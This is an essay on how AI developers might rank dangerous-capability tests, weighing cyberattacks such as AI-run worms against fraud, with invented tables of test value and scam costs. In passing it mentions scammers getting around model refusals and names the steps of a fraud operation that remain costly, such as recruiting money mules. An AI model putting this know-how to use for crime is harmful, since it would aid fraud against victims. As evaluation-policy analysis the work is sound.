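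A developer that ranked tests by the worst possible outcome would start with biological weapons. Among the crimes covered here, it would put exploits for worms and attacks on power grids first and fraud last. Current practice is close to this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) bases its cyber thresholds on extreme risk, though it says clear thresholds are hard to set because the security landscape keeps changing. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks. Fraud was not one of the five, although the category they rated most severe, dangerous capabilities, includes skill at persuasion.

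This ranking ignores large losses that build up slowly. If AI added 10% to individual losses for five years, victims would lose an extra $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey if it happened all at once. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that safety frameworks may overlook such losses. Some of the dramatic cases are also smaller than they sound. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, a state cuts off power to about a million American customers. They put the direct losses in the billions of dollars, which may be less than a 5% rise in fraud would cost every year.

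Supporters of the worst-case ranking can reply that many people already work against fraud. Banks, phone companies and police see scams as they happen, and banks lose money if they do nothing. Before a model's release, only its developer and a few outside testers can find out whether it writes exploits for worms, so it makes sense for them to look for the dangers that nobody else can see yet. This is a good argument about who should run which tests, but a weaker one for the claim that fraud matters less.

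### Tests that give early warning

A test can also give defenders time to prepare if it shows that an ability is on its way. The best tasks for this purpose are those that models have only just begun to manage. If a model already completes 98% of a test, even a much better model can hardly score higher. If every model scores zero, evaluators can't tell whether success is one year away or ten.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in one set of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute can therefore no longer properly measure how long a task these models can handle, and it needs harder tasks early. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a task eight times as long as the current limit would come within reach in about 14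 months.

By this standard, developers should first test models on long attacks in which defenders fight back, because models have mostly shown their skill in simulations where mistakes have few consequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected skills such as hiding from defenders. Tests of whether models can run worms also belong near the top. Scientific American reports that researchers have built an AI-driven worm in an isolated virtual environment.

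Most short tests of fraud would rank near the bottom, since models already write convincing messages. A test in which the AI runs a scam for a month without human help would rank much higher. If the AI makes a mistake every few days now, evaluators could track the time between mistakes as it grows.

Fraud might also give early warning of other crimes, because scammers are quick to try new models. Hackers could later use the scammers' methods for getting around refusals. But skill at friendly conversation doesn't predict skill at finding software flaws, so a developer couldn't use a test of one in place of a test of the other.

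### What would the result change?

So far each ranking has started from how bad a crime is. A developer also has to ask whether it would act differently after seeing the result. In simplified form,

value of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × harm that the new decision prevents

All the figures in this example are invented:

| Test | Harm AI could add per year | Chance the result changes a decision | Harm the change prevents | Value of the test |
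|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model befriend a stranger by text? | $10 billion | 2% | $500 million | $10 million |
| How cheaply can it hold 10,000 such conversations? | $10 billion | 30% | $500 million | $150 million |
| Can it develop exploits for a worm? | $3 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million |

The worm test ranks above the fraud test, even though fraud does over three times as much harm. The fraud test is worth little because researchers have already answered its question in experiments, and nobody would cancel a release over a slightly higher score. Refusals wouldn't help much against fraud either, because the friendly messages look harmless.

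The worm test is different because only the strongest models are likely to pass it. If a new model passes, its developer can hold it back while defenders fix their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Even a delay of a few months can prevent a lot of damage if no other available model has the same ability.

Developers therefore needn't test first for the crime that AI automates first. Once criminals are widely using AI for a task, it is clear that AI can do it, so another test of that ability adds little. The crime is no less important, but a developer could reasonably skip the first test in the table and spend the money on finding and closing scammers' accounts.

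This way of ranking tests also has a flaw, because a developer that has already decided to do nothing about fraud can give every fraud test a value of zero. Other people's decisions should count too. If a published test showed that AI could fool the voice checks that banks use on the phone, banks could replace those checks even if the developer changed nothing.

### Measuring price and scale

The second test in the table is more useful than the first because its result could change how a developer runs its service. The developer might limit how many conversations a new account can hold, or have staff review suspicious accounts within an hour instead of a week. To choose well between such measures, the developer needs to know what scams cost and how many a criminal can run at once.

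Price matters for hacking too. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), says the effect of AI on cyber risk depends partly on computing power and economic incentives. BIS estimates that cheap models can carry out an attack for as little as $50 to $100. Suppose two models get through the same practice network, one for $500 and the other for $50. Both pass the test, but if an attempt brings in $200 on average, only the cheaper model would make a criminal a profit.

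A basket of prices for fraud could show what to test next. In this invented example, which includes the costs of failed attempts, a gang steals $10,000 from one victim.

| Step | Cost without AI | Share of total | Cost with AI | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting strangers | $100 | 3% | $50 | 3% |
| Conversation | $1,500 | 50% | $150 | 9% |
| Getting the final payment | $400 | 13% | $400 | 25% |
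| Moving the money | $1,000 | 33% | $1,000 | 63% |
| Total | $3,000 | | $1,600 | |

Conversation is the largest cost without AI, but with AI it falls below the 10% at which Rodriguez and colleagues count a step as a bottleneck. Making it free would save the gang only another $150. The two largest costs are now moving the money and getting the final payment. Evaluators would learn more by testing whether a model can recruit money mules, or persuade a victim to ignore a bank's warning, than by testing its conversation again.

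Testers shouldn't drop the conversation test, because a gang's profits depend on revenue as well as costs. If a new model persuaded twice as many people to pay, the gang would earn more even if the prices it paid stayed the same. Running a cheap test on each new model would be enough to detect an increase that large.

Collecting real prices would take some work, because developers can see how many messages a scammer's account sends and how long it lasts before they close it, but not what the gang pays its launderers. Police and researchers who study criminal markets know more about those payments. Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel to bring such evidence together. It would track a set of crimes, weighted by the damage they do, and judge from time to time whether AI had increased the damage from any of them by, say, 20%.
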